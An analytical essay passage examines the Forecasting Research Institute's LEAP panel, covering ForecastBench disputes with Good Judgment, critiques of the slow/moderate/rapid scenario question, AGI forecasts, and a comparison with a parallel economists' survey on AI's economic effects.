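When FRI published the results in February 2026, it described the superforecasters as the most "bullish" group on automated forecasting. Good Judgment, the company through which FRI recruited them, objected to the word. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that FRI's blog post left out a passage from the full report. In it, FRI explained that many panelists thought the test favoured AI:

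- Many of the questions concern the weather, sport and financial data, where a system that can process a lot of numbers has an advantage.
- The humans and the AI systems answered different questions, so FRI has to adjust the scores for difficulty, which adds uncertainty.
- New AI systems enter every two weeks, and one of them may eventually pass the mark by luck.

If 20 systems each have an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

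Good Judgment is right that an early date need not mean a high opinion of AI. A superforecaster could answer 2028 because the test seemed easy to beat. But the blog post acknowledged in the same paragraph that people disagreed about the significance of the achievement, though it left out their reasons. Good Judgment also has money at stake, because it sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, companies and charities, which might buy fewer if software could do as well. FRI has an interest in people taking its benchmark seriously.

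At the time, Good Judgment could still cite the results in its favour, as the superforecasters led the overall leaderboard. On *market questions*, which ForecastBench takes from prediction platforms, their error score was 0.40, compared with 0.59 for the best AI system.

That lead did not last long. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. It had also overtaken the superforecasters on market questions. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters in May on *dataset questions*, which the institute generates automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices.

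"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker finding than "equal". FRI tested the assumption that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these is low enough to rule out equality, but a test with too few questions would also fail to rule it out even if the superforecasters were better. FRI acknowledges that the comparison with its 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

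Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) criticizes the comparison on broader grounds. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, but here they mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data. An AI system might also do well by copying the market prices it sees. In an earlier test, forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices FRI had shown it.

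Good Judgment supports its case by noting that professionals at Metaculus, another forecasting platform, had beaten AI systems by a large margin in every quarterly contest. Later results no longer show such a margin. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 difference could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals and the AI systems forecast the same questions at the same time, so the objection that the human score is outdated does not apply. Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every individual AI system.

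Robert de Neufville also now thinks, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), that language models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they could not compete. However, he compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches. He also works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so his commercial interest is the opposite of Good Judgment's.

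In Wave 5, the panel forecast when AI would beat the benchmark, so matching it would not resolve the question. If a system beats it in 2027, the median forecast will have been one year too late among superforecasters, three years among experts and six among the public. FRI will also have to decide which human score counts. If the autumn round produces a higher standard, a system could beat the score that panelists had in mind when they answered but fall short of the new one.

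### Which group has forecast best?

In Todd's ranking of forecasts about the past year and a half, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, experts did better but were still too cautious, and AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. FRI does not appear to have published its own accuracy comparison of LEAP's groups by early December 2026, so Todd's is the most direct attempt to score them. It is informal, because Todd chose the examples, mixed LEAP questions with other predictions and was also assessing his own record.

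The evidence that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks is still strong. In Wave 1, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the programming test from Wave 4, Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, nearly four times the median expert's forecast for 2026.

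The evidence about which group did best is much weaker. On four of the questions above, the experts and the superforecasters gave these answers:

| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI helps solve a Millennium problem by 2030 | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| First model to reach eight hours at 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
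| First AI system to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 |

The superforecasters expected faster progress on all four, though only slightly on the first two. But Murphy and colleagues found that in the first three waves superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts overall, and Todd also ranks them below the experts. Which group expects more progress therefore depends on which questions are chosen.

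Forecasts also differ much more within each group than between the groups. If the Millennium question resolves "Yes" for 2030, the two groups' median forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.634 and 0.632. If it resolves "Yes" for 2040, a quarter of the experts will score better than 0.04 and another quarter worse than 0.49. A policymaker seeking advice on AI and mathematics would have gained far more by choosing the right experts than by asking superforecasters instead, which would have made almost no difference.

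Even a consistent lead would prove less than it seems to, because the questions are closely related. The Millennium question has three dates, and a "Yes" for 2027 would also mean "Yes" for 2030 and 2040. The median expert would then receive three scores, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, from one event. FrontierMath, programming tests and METR's time horizons are less closely linked, but they all rise when new models improve faster than expected.

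If neither of two groups has special insight but one always forecasts faster progress, that group will win on all ten questions about capabilities when AI advances quickly and lose on all ten when it stalls. Ten wins would be impressive if the questions were independent, but here the outcomes all depend on the pace of AI progress, so ten wins are little more evidence of skill than one lucky guess.

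Statisticians express the same idea with an effective number of questions. If there are *n* questions and the difference between the groups' scores has a correlation of *r* between any two of them, then

**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

Ten questions with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent questions. A hundred are equivalent to just under 2. Adding benchmarks of the same kind would therefore barely help FRI find the better forecasters. It needs questions on which people who expect fast progress could be wrong.

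LEAP has some of these, especially on adoption and the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Revenue may also be an exception to his general finding, because his forecast that the leading AI developers would earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may be too high. A panelist who foresaw both the jump in mathematics and the slow effect on employment would have shown more skill than one who predicted rapid change in everything.

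Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that an earlier survey's median benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, on which the median forecast was 20 points too low. Alexander thinks forecasters underestimate AI every year, but reports that some specialists deny there is a systematic problem.

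The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a broader test because its questions went beyond AI. By mid-2025, 38 of them had resolved. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, the Forecasting Research Institute found. On AI, both groups expected too little. Language models scored much higher than they had forecast on three tests called MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

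FRI also found no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks. This is a setback for one of LEAP's main aims, which is to use early results to identify whose long-range views deserve attention. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters expect the same things on average, giving more weight to the accurate ones will not change the long-range forecast much.

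The result does not rule out a modest relationship. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score, which makes any real correlation look weaker. LEAP should eventually have many more resolved questions per person, which would let FRI measure individual skill more precisely, provided the questions don't all depend on how quickly the next models improve.

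## Forecasting the panel's own verdict: slow, moderate or rapid progress

Benchmarks and time horizons measure particular skills, but no published statistic measures how capable AI is overall. In Wave 1, FRI therefore described three possible futures and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. The experts' answers averaged 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, leaving 49% for moderate. FRI at first reported these figures as the chances of each future, although it had asked for the share of panelists who would choose each one.

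### The three futures

FRI wrote several paragraphs about each scenario. The main differences are:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI can do about half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | AI reviews the literature but rarely solves hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants make quick but incremental advances | AI compresses years of research into days, weeks or months |
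| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels fit for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, unaided and as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and also fix the plumbing |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

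The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts only if using it costs no more than paying a suitable professional for the same time in 2025, and AI is typically at least as reliable as people who do the task for a living. FRI acknowledged that progress might be fast in some areas and slow in others, and asked respondents to choose the scenario that matched best overall.

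All three groups expected "moderate" to get the most votes. On average, superforecasters gave "rapid" 14% and the public gave it 26%. The middle half of the experts gave it between 10% and 30%, and a tenth of all the experts gave it 50% or more.

The rationales suggest that panelists could agree about the future and still vote differently. Murphy and colleagues quote two panelists who extrapolated METR's time horizons to about 2030 and concluded that AI will be able to do software work that takes people weeks or months. One thought this mostly fitted the moderate scenario, while the other cited it in support of the rapid one.

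### Three ways to settle a question

FRI prefers to settle questions with outside data or independent research, which it calls "ground truth". If it can't find any, it will ask panelists on the resolution date for a *nowcast*, their best estimate of the true value at that moment. It may instead use an *intersubjective metric*, which scores people by comparing their answers with others'.

Murphy and colleagues name two possible metrics. One is *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters predict the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters and score well if they come close. If they expect the other group to try to forecast accurately, their own honest estimate is usually a good prediction of that group's median. But forecasters who know something the other group doesn't will score worse if they use it.

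In *choice matching*, respondents choose an answer and predict how many others will choose each option. Their reward depends partly on the accuracy of their own prediction and partly on the average accuracy of everyone who chose the same answer. Respondents usually expect people who share their view to predict best, so they have a reason to choose the answer they believe.

FRI lists the scenario question under ground truth, and Murphy and colleagues state that no question in the first three waves uses intersubjective resolution. No outside body will announce which scenario has occurred, but in December 2030 FRI will ask the panel, "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date?" The 2025 forecasts are predictions of how the panel will answer, so FRI can score them against the number of votes for each scenario, which will be a fact even though each vote is subjective.

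As with the question about cognitive limitations, the answer will depend on who votes. FRI planned LEAP as a three-year project starting in June 2025, so the vote falls more than two years after the planned end. If the panel no longer exists or its composition has changed significantly, FRI will recruit another with the mix of professions it gave respondents in Wave 1:

| Profession | Mix given to respondents | Experts in the first three waves |
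|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 40% | 22% |
| Economics | 10% | 20% |
| Industry | 15% | 22% |
| Policy | 35% | 35% |

The panel's makeup had therefore changed a good deal by the time FRI published its first results. This may not matter much, because the professions gave similar forecasts on most questions, but they might disagree more when they look back in 2030.

Panelists who vote in 2030 will also have a stake in the result. Someone who forecast that 60% would choose "rapid" will score better if the actual share is close to 60%. One vote among 300 moves the share by only a third of a percentage point, so few people would gain much by voting dishonestly. FRI told respondents it would use an intersubjective metric to encourage truthful answers, apparently in the 2030 vote.

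### One figure for three quantities

Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, noticed that FRI had reported the answers to a question it had not asked. After several attempts to explain the problem, Bouchard turned for help to titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the same site, who published a detailed analysis. It distinguishes three quantities:

- **The probability of rapid progress.** The launch paper originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.
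- **The probability that the panel will choose "rapid".** A footnote in the same paper described the question this way. titotal takes it to mean the chance that "rapid" will be the most common answer.
- **The share of panelists who will choose "rapid".** This is what FRI asked for.

In a comment on FRI's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, Bouchard compared the mistake to confusing a candidate's share of the vote with the chance of winning. A forecast that Joe Biden would get 55% of the vote in 2020 did not mean he had a 55% chance of becoming president. Like LEAP's point estimates, a vote-share forecast also does not show how confident the forecaster is.

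titotal uses an example to show how far apart the first two quantities can be. Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert thinks that the panel will say "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't.

| What happens | Chance | Chance that the panel then says "rapid" | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is rapid | 23% | 90% | 20.7% |
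| Progress is not rapid | 77% | 20% | 15.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 36.1% |

The expert should therefore give a 36% chance that the panel will say "rapid", although the expert's own probability of rapid progress is only 23%. Even if the panel had no bias towards "rapid" and were wrong 10% of the time whether or not progress was rapid, the answer would still be 28%. A false "rapid" is more likely than a missed one because the expert thinks progress probably won't be rapid.

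titotal argues that the two figures agree only if the expert trusts the panel completely. That is slightly too strong, because they also agree if the two kinds of error happen to cancel out. In this example, that would require the panel to say "rapid" wrongly about 3% of the time instead of 20%. But there is no reason to expect such a balance.

For the share of panelists, titotal imagines a panel of 57 people and an expert who expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and about 11 if it isn't. The expert still sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. Under the squared-error rule that FRI uses for point estimates, the best answer is the weighted average of the two outcomes:

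(0.23 × 49) + (0.77 × 11) = 19.7 people, or about 35% of the panel

If forecasts were scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 11 people, about a fifth of the panel. The expert's forecast of 35%, or 20 people, is a compromise between two possible outcomes, and the expert doesn't expect exactly 20 people to choose "rapid" in either.

Running this example backwards shows how little the published average reveals. Suppose an expert answers 23% and reasons in this way. If *p* is the expert's probability of rapid progress, then

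0.86*p* + 0.19(1 − *p*) = 0.23

which gives a *p* of only about 6%. But if the expert expects just 5% of the panel to choose "rapid" wrongly, *p* is about 22%. The same answer can therefore come from someone who nearly rules out rapid progress and someone who thinks it has more than a one-in-five chance. FRI would need to know what each respondent expected of the panel to tell them apart.

Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation. titotal points out that the question runs to three and a half pages, most of it about the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what FRI is asking. Many people may instead have given their own probability of each future. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, acknowledged in a comment on the forum that he had made this mistake. Others may have answered correctly, so the average probably mixes at least two quantities in unknown proportions.

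### What FRI changed and what it defended

FRI accepted the criticism of its wording and corrected the paper in three places, along with its launch post. The corrected text says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This matches the question, but it is still wrong about anyone who instead gave their own probability of rapid progress, and rewording the report can't establish what respondents meant.

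FRI also defended the question, partly on the grounds, titotal reports, that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. If FRI had asked only for the probability of each scenario, it would have had no agreed answer to score the forecasts against. titotal grants that this is a good reason to make some questions scorable, but argues that questions that can't be scored are also worth asking. FRI evidently agrees, because the same wave included a question about AI's impact on society that FRI said it would never resolve.

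Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, added that the question separates a respondent's own view from the group's. He imagined an expert called Bob who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's opinion is worthless as evidence about AI, but he may still predict his colleagues' answers well, and FRI can reward him for doing so.

titotal replies that a single number can't separate the two views. A respondent might answer 50% because rapid progress has an even chance and everyone will recognise it if it comes. Another might answer 50% because the panelists will choose at random whatever happens. Karger's argument is therefore stronger as a case for also asking about the panel than as a case for asking only about it. Another commenter on titotal's post offered a further defence, which is that people sometimes answer more honestly about others than about themselves.

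Karger also objected to the weight critics gave the mistake. He wrote that the paper had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the error did not invalidate them. The error does weaken the finding that experts expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. Murphy and colleagues based that finding on forecasts about white-collar jobs, the Millennium problems and the three scenarios. The first two still support it, but only the scenario question dealt with AI's abilities in general.

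The mistake also makes a minor result hard to interpret. Experts expected more AI progress than the public on most questions, while on this question the public's average for "rapid" was higher, at 26% compared with 23%. Murphy and colleagues presented this as an exception to the pattern, but members of the public were forecasting how a panel of experts would vote. Someone who thinks of AI experts as enthusiasts could expect many of them to say "rapid" while personally expecting much less progress. The difference may therefore reflect the public's view of experts rather than of AI.

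To avoid these problems, titotal proposes asking three kinds of question:

- What chance do you give to slow, moderate and rapid progress?
- What is the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common answer?
- If you judge that progress was rapid, what percentage of the panel will agree with you? The same question follows for slow and moderate progress.

The first question captures what respondents believe about AI, and FRI could score the other two. Scoring the last one would need care because it depends on each respondent's own judgement in 2030, and people could improve their score by claiming to see whichever scenario made their forecast look best. Even so, choice matching already requires something close to this, asking for both an opinion and a prediction about other people's opinions. The extra questions would lengthen the survey, and titotal suggests dropping one of the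 scored questions if three are too many. In a separate survey of economists and other groups, Karger and colleagues asked directly for the probability of each scenario.

### Is "slow" really slow?

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves, and rewording the results doesn't answer that objection. The slow scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs and make songs as good as a major label's releases. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching this level by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%. If the lowest option assumes this much progress, respondents may conclude that the survey's designers consider it the minimum, and raise their own expectations.

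FRI's summaries of the results also did not match the slow scenario. The launch paper originally said that "slow" progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels", with few improvements. Readers would think that the average expert had given near-stagnation a 28% chance, but respondents had read a scenario with household robots and AI programmers.

Part of the answer is that FRI asked which scenario would be the best match, not which would come true in every detail. Someone who expected no progress at all should therefore have chosen "slow", the closest of the three. Bouchard had separately complained that FRI left out the best-match qualification when it reported the results, and FRI agreed to add it. But with that qualification, the 28% covers everything from complete stagnation to AI that can do half of an experienced programmer's day-long jobs, and nobody can tell how it is divided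 across that range.

Events since the survey have gone against Bouchard on software and mathematics:

- **Software.** The slow scenario has AI doing about half of eight-hour freelance jobs in 2030. By November 2026, METR had measured public models completing half of its tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours. METR's tasks are not freelance jobs, but the margin is large and four years remain.
- **Research.** In the slow scenario, AI "rarely" solves difficult problems and people are still responsible for almost all breakthroughs. In the autumn of 2026, AI was credited with settling the Navier-Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis within ten weeks of each other. In mathematics at least, AI has already passed the slow scenario.

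Bouchard has a better case on household robots, citing three forecasts. Forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a reliable general household robot in mid-2032. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, expected a general-purpose humanoid for chores in about 2035. Experts surveyed in 2020 and 2021 estimated that within ten years machines could automate 47% of the time people spend washing dishes.

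None of these forecasts closely matches the slow scenario, in which robots need to manage only some modern homes, may work slowly and may need human help. A robot could meet that description years before it qualified as reliable and general. The forecasts do show that specialists disagree about whether even modest household robots will exist by 2030, so such robots are an odd thing to include in a baseline.

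The 2030 vote may therefore be hard to interpret even if everyone votes honestly. AI could match the rapid scenario in mathematics and the moderate one in software while robots still struggled with kitchen tasks. In 2025, one panelist predicted rapid progress in most areas but only moderate progress in robotics, and expected opinion to remain divided because AI's uneven performance would give both sides evidence.

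AI's later progress also doesn't settle Bouchard's point about wording, because even a scenario that turns out to be accurate could have raised respondents' estimates in 2025. FRI could have measured this by giving a random half of the panel a fourth option, in which AI hardly improves. If the average for "rapid" were lower in that half, the original list had raised people's estimates.

### When most panelists will agree that AGI exists

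FRI used a similar form in Wave 8, in April and May 2026. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) exists. It then asked in what year this would happen, if it did. In the main text of its post on the wave, the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

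- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median expert put the chance of agreement at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

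This question is better than the one in Wave 1 in one respect. Most panelists will either agree that AGI exists or not, so respondents are giving a probability instead of a share of the vote. But most panelists might be persuaded before AGI exists, or they might take years to accept that a system met such a demanding definition. FRI also planned the panel to last only until 2028, so the forecasts depend on who counts as a LEAP panelist decades later.

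FRI's headline again dropped these qualifications. It announced that most experts expect AGI this century and gave 2050 as the median date. The year 2050 applies only if most panelists do eventually agree, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Combining the two answers gives lower chances:

| Year | Chance if most panelists agree before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
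| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, roughly seven years later than the headline suggests. This date is approximate because the two medians may come from different experts.

A footnote in the same post also defines AGI differently, dating it to the first year in which a commercial system does better than the best humans at the great majority of non-physical tasks. Beating the best person in the world is much harder than beating someone in the top tenth of a profession, but the footnote sets no limit on cost and does not require success in every occupation. A system could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other, and the post doesn't explain the difference. Comparing 2050 with another survey's date for AGI requires knowing which definition the panelists used.

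### The scenarios as conditions

The slow and rapid scenarios are also the conditions for the paired forecasts that FRI collected in Wave 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for experts:

| Outcome | After slow progress | After rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
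| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

FRI summarises the catastrophe forecasts as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The experts also gave about a 25% chance that, after rapid progress, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

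Used this way, the scenarios avoid the problem titotal identified, because panelists only have to imagine a future rather than predict a vote. But before FRI can score these forecasts, it will have to decide which future happened. The panel's vote in December 2030 could settle that, though not very convincingly if, for example, 40% of panelists chose "moderate" and 35% chose "rapid".

Bouchard's objection also affects how to read the difference between the two columns. If a panelist took "slow" to mean that AI would barely improve, the difference is the effect of nearly all future progress. If the panelist followed the scenario as written, it is only the effect of progress beyond an already capable assistant. AI has also surpassed part of the slow scenario since the survey closed, so some forecasts in that column may be for a future that is no longer possible.

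The Wave 9 answers do allow a rough check on the disputed 23%. In its post on automated risk forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the experts' forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe with no scenario attached: 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These should be averages of the risks in the different scenarios, weighted by how likely each scenario is. Suppose that moderate progress is exactly as dangerous as slow progress, and let *w* be the probability of rapid progress. For 2050,

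5*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 2

so *w* is 25%. The same calculation for 2030 gives 24%. If moderate progress is more dangerous than slow progress, as seems likely, *w* must be lower.

The experts' risk forecasts are therefore consistent with a probability of rapid progress of up to about a quarter. The calculation is crude, since it combines medians that may come from different people and uses rounded figures. If the unrounded figure for 2030 were 0.25%, the result would be 18%, and if it were 0.35%, the result would be 29%. The calculation suggests that 23% may not have been far from the experts' real opinion, but it can't rule out a much lower figure.

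## A second survey with a different sample: economists and the effects of AI

FRI and researchers from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale and other universities also ran a survey with a different sample, which can be used to check LEAP's results. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the American public to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Respondents gave one set of forecasts based on everything they expected to happen, and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress.

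LEAP's panel answered a shortened version of the survey between 9 February and 2 March 2026, so two separately recruited samples forecast many of the same things at nearly the same time.

### How the economists were chosen

Karger and colleagues wanted 50 economists from each of three groups:

- **Economists who study AI.** They needed at least one publication on the economics of AI. Using AI as a research tool did not count.
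- **Economists who study growth or technological change.** They needed a publication in either field.
- **Well-known economists.** This group covered Nobel laureates, highly ranked authors, senior officials and members of the US Economic Experts Panel.

Everyone also needed a doctorate in economics or a related field and a job as an economist at an organisation based in an OECD country. An AI agent searched the web to check many of the candidates against these criteria, and the researchers used an improved version to check respondents again at the end. Ninety economists completed the survey and 69 passed this final check: 24 who study AI, 43 who study growth or technology, and two from the well-known group. That last group was small even though the researchers had invited every Nobel laureate in economics.

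| Group | Economists' survey | LEAP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 54 |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 52 | 126 |
| Computer scientists | None | 51 |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 55 |
| Public | 401 | 706 |

The economists' survey took eight hours on average, while the median expert spent 44 minutes on each early LEAP wave. Experts in the economists' survey received $100 an hour for five to ten hours. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and 147 finished, or 3%, less than half of LEAP's rate.

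At least one superforecaster, the blogger Bayesian Investor, answered both the economists' survey and LEAP's February wave (*FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts*, 2026). Karger and colleagues do not report how many other people answered both surveys. Several other superforecasters probably did, because FRI recruited the superforecasters for both surveys from a small pool. Some economists could have too, since both surveys invited members of the US Economic Experts Panel and used similar searches of the RePEc database.

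### Weights that matter more than LEAP's

The economists who responded were less senior than those invited, and a larger share were European. Only 26% had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of the sampling frame, and 35% were based in North America, compared with 55%. Because the sample was small, Karger and colleagues weighted the economists on only these two traits, rather than the seven LEAP uses. They did not weight the responses of the AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters or public sample.

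The largest weight is about 13 times the smallest, and one economist has about 6% of the total weight. Weighting changes some of the headline results, including the forecast for the labour force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% in 2025. Without weights, the median economist expects it to be 58% in 2050 after rapid AI progress. With weights, the forecast is 55%, so the expected fall grows from 4.6 points to 7.6. Karger and colleagues call the effect of weighting minimal in one passage and moderate to large for this question in another. The second description is more accurate, although the change is still small compared with the economists' uncertainty about 2050.

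### How far the answers agree

The economic forecasts are close. These are the median economists' central forecasts:

| Outcome | Economists' survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth to 2030, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, after rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Annual GDP growth for 2050, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, after rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 4.0% |
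| Labour force participation in 2050, after rapid AI progress | 55% | 55% |
| Share of wealth owned by the richest 10% in 2050, after rapid AI progress | 80% | 80% |

The economists' forecast of labour force participation matches LEAP's exactly only after weighting; the unweighted figure is 58%. Their forecast of growth in 2050 after rapid progress matches LEAP's 4% only before weighting. Gaps this small are therefore weak evidence of differences between the samples.

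The growth forecasts for 2050 may also cover different periods. Karger and colleagues asked about average annual growth from the beginning of 2045 to the beginning of 2050. According to Bayesian Investor, LEAP asked about the period from 2030 to 2050. If growth rose steadily from 3% to 5% over those 20 years, it would average 4% over the full period but about 4.75% over the last five years. Anyone who expects growth to accelerate should therefore give a lower answer to the LEAP question. LEAP's economists gave the higher answer, so the real gap may be wider than the table shows.

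Comparing the two surveys' experts as a whole, instead of just their economists, can be misleading because economists make up 57% of the experts in one survey and 23% in the other. For growth to 2030 after rapid progress, LEAP's economists gave a lower median forecast than the other survey's economists, but LEAP's experts as a whole gave a higher one (4% compared with 3.5%). LEAP's computer scientists, who have no counterpart in the other survey, forecast 5%.

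The samples differ much more over how fast AI will progress. These are the median answers for the slow and rapid scenarios:

| Group | Slow: economists' survey | Slow: LEAP | Rapid: economists' survey | Rapid: LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 30% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 41% | 26% | 10% | 15% |
| Public | 30% | 28% | 19% | 20% |

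The median economist in LEAP gave rapid progress twice the probability that the median economist in the other survey did, a gap of ten percentage points. Judging by the spread of answers, the gap's standard error is about three points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Karger and colleagues suggest that the makeup of the samples or the timing could explain it. Their survey opened in October, and LEAP's respondents all answered in February or early March, after four more months of AI progress. But the two samples of the public gave almost the same answers, so if news about AI caused the gap, that news must have affected economists more than the public.

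Economists can disagree this much about AI and still agree on growth because they expect even rapid progress to have a modest effect by 2030. In the economists' survey, the median growth forecasts were 2% if progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. Weighting these forecasts by that survey's median scenario probabilities gives growth of 2.4%. Using LEAP's probabilities instead gives 2.6%, so two samples with quite different views about AI could still make similar forecasts of growth to 2030.

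The same pattern appears within the economists' survey. Karger and colleagues attribute 0.3% of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 to disagreement about which scenario will occur and 16.1% to disagreement about what would follow from each. Most of the rest comes from individual economists' uncertainty.

### What the scenario question asked this time

Karger and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a panel of AI experts, economists and policy researchers at the end of 2030, and to give the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. This is one of the three questions that titotal proposed. The researchers told respondents to allow for both uncertainty about AI and disagreement among the experts.

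In LEAP's first wave, respondents had instead forecast the share of panelists who would choose each scenario. The average answers were:

| Survey and group | What respondents forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP Wave 1, experts | Share of the panel's votes | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists' survey, economists | Chance of being the most common choice | 39% | 47% | 14% |
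| Economists' survey, AI company staff and policy researchers | Chance of being the most common choice | 38% | 46% | 16% |

If LEAP's experts had been confident that the votes would split 28% to 49% to 23%, they should have been almost certain that "moderate" would win. The other survey's experts put the chance of that below 50%. The two sets of answers are compatible only if respondents were very unsure which future would come about and expected the panel to recognise it.

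How much the answers should differ depends on how well the panel is expected to do. Suppose a LEAP expert thinks that 70% of the panel will choose the correct scenario, whichever it is, and that the rest will split evenly between the other two. If *p* is the chance that a scenario comes true, its expected share of the vote is

0.70*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*)

An expert who forecasts vote shares of 28% for slow progress, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid on this basis must think the scenarios have chances of about 24%, 62% and 15%. The correct scenario always wins the vote in this example, so those are also the chances of each being the most common choice. The economists' 14% for rapid progress is close to the 15% expected, but their 39% for slow and 47% for moderate are far from 24% and 62%. The change of wording could therefore explain the lower figure for "rapid" but not the whole pattern.

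LEAP's February wave is a better clue because it went to the same panel as Wave 1. The median expert again gave "rapid" 20%, and the middle half of the answers again ran from 10% to 30%. Bayesian Investor calls the February questions equivalent to those in the economists' survey. If LEAP used that survey's wording, switching from vote shares to probabilities barely changed the panel's answers. The simplest explanation is that many panelists gave their own probability of rapid progress both times.

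That evidence is only suggestive. Karger and colleagues do not reproduce LEAP's February wording, and if FRI repeated the Wave 1 question, similar answers would be expected. Part of the gap between the two surveys could then come from comparing probabilities with vote shares. Even if the wording did change, panelists may have become more confident about rapid progress since the summer, which could have hidden the effect of the new wording. Identical quartiles are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people tend to answer in round numbers.

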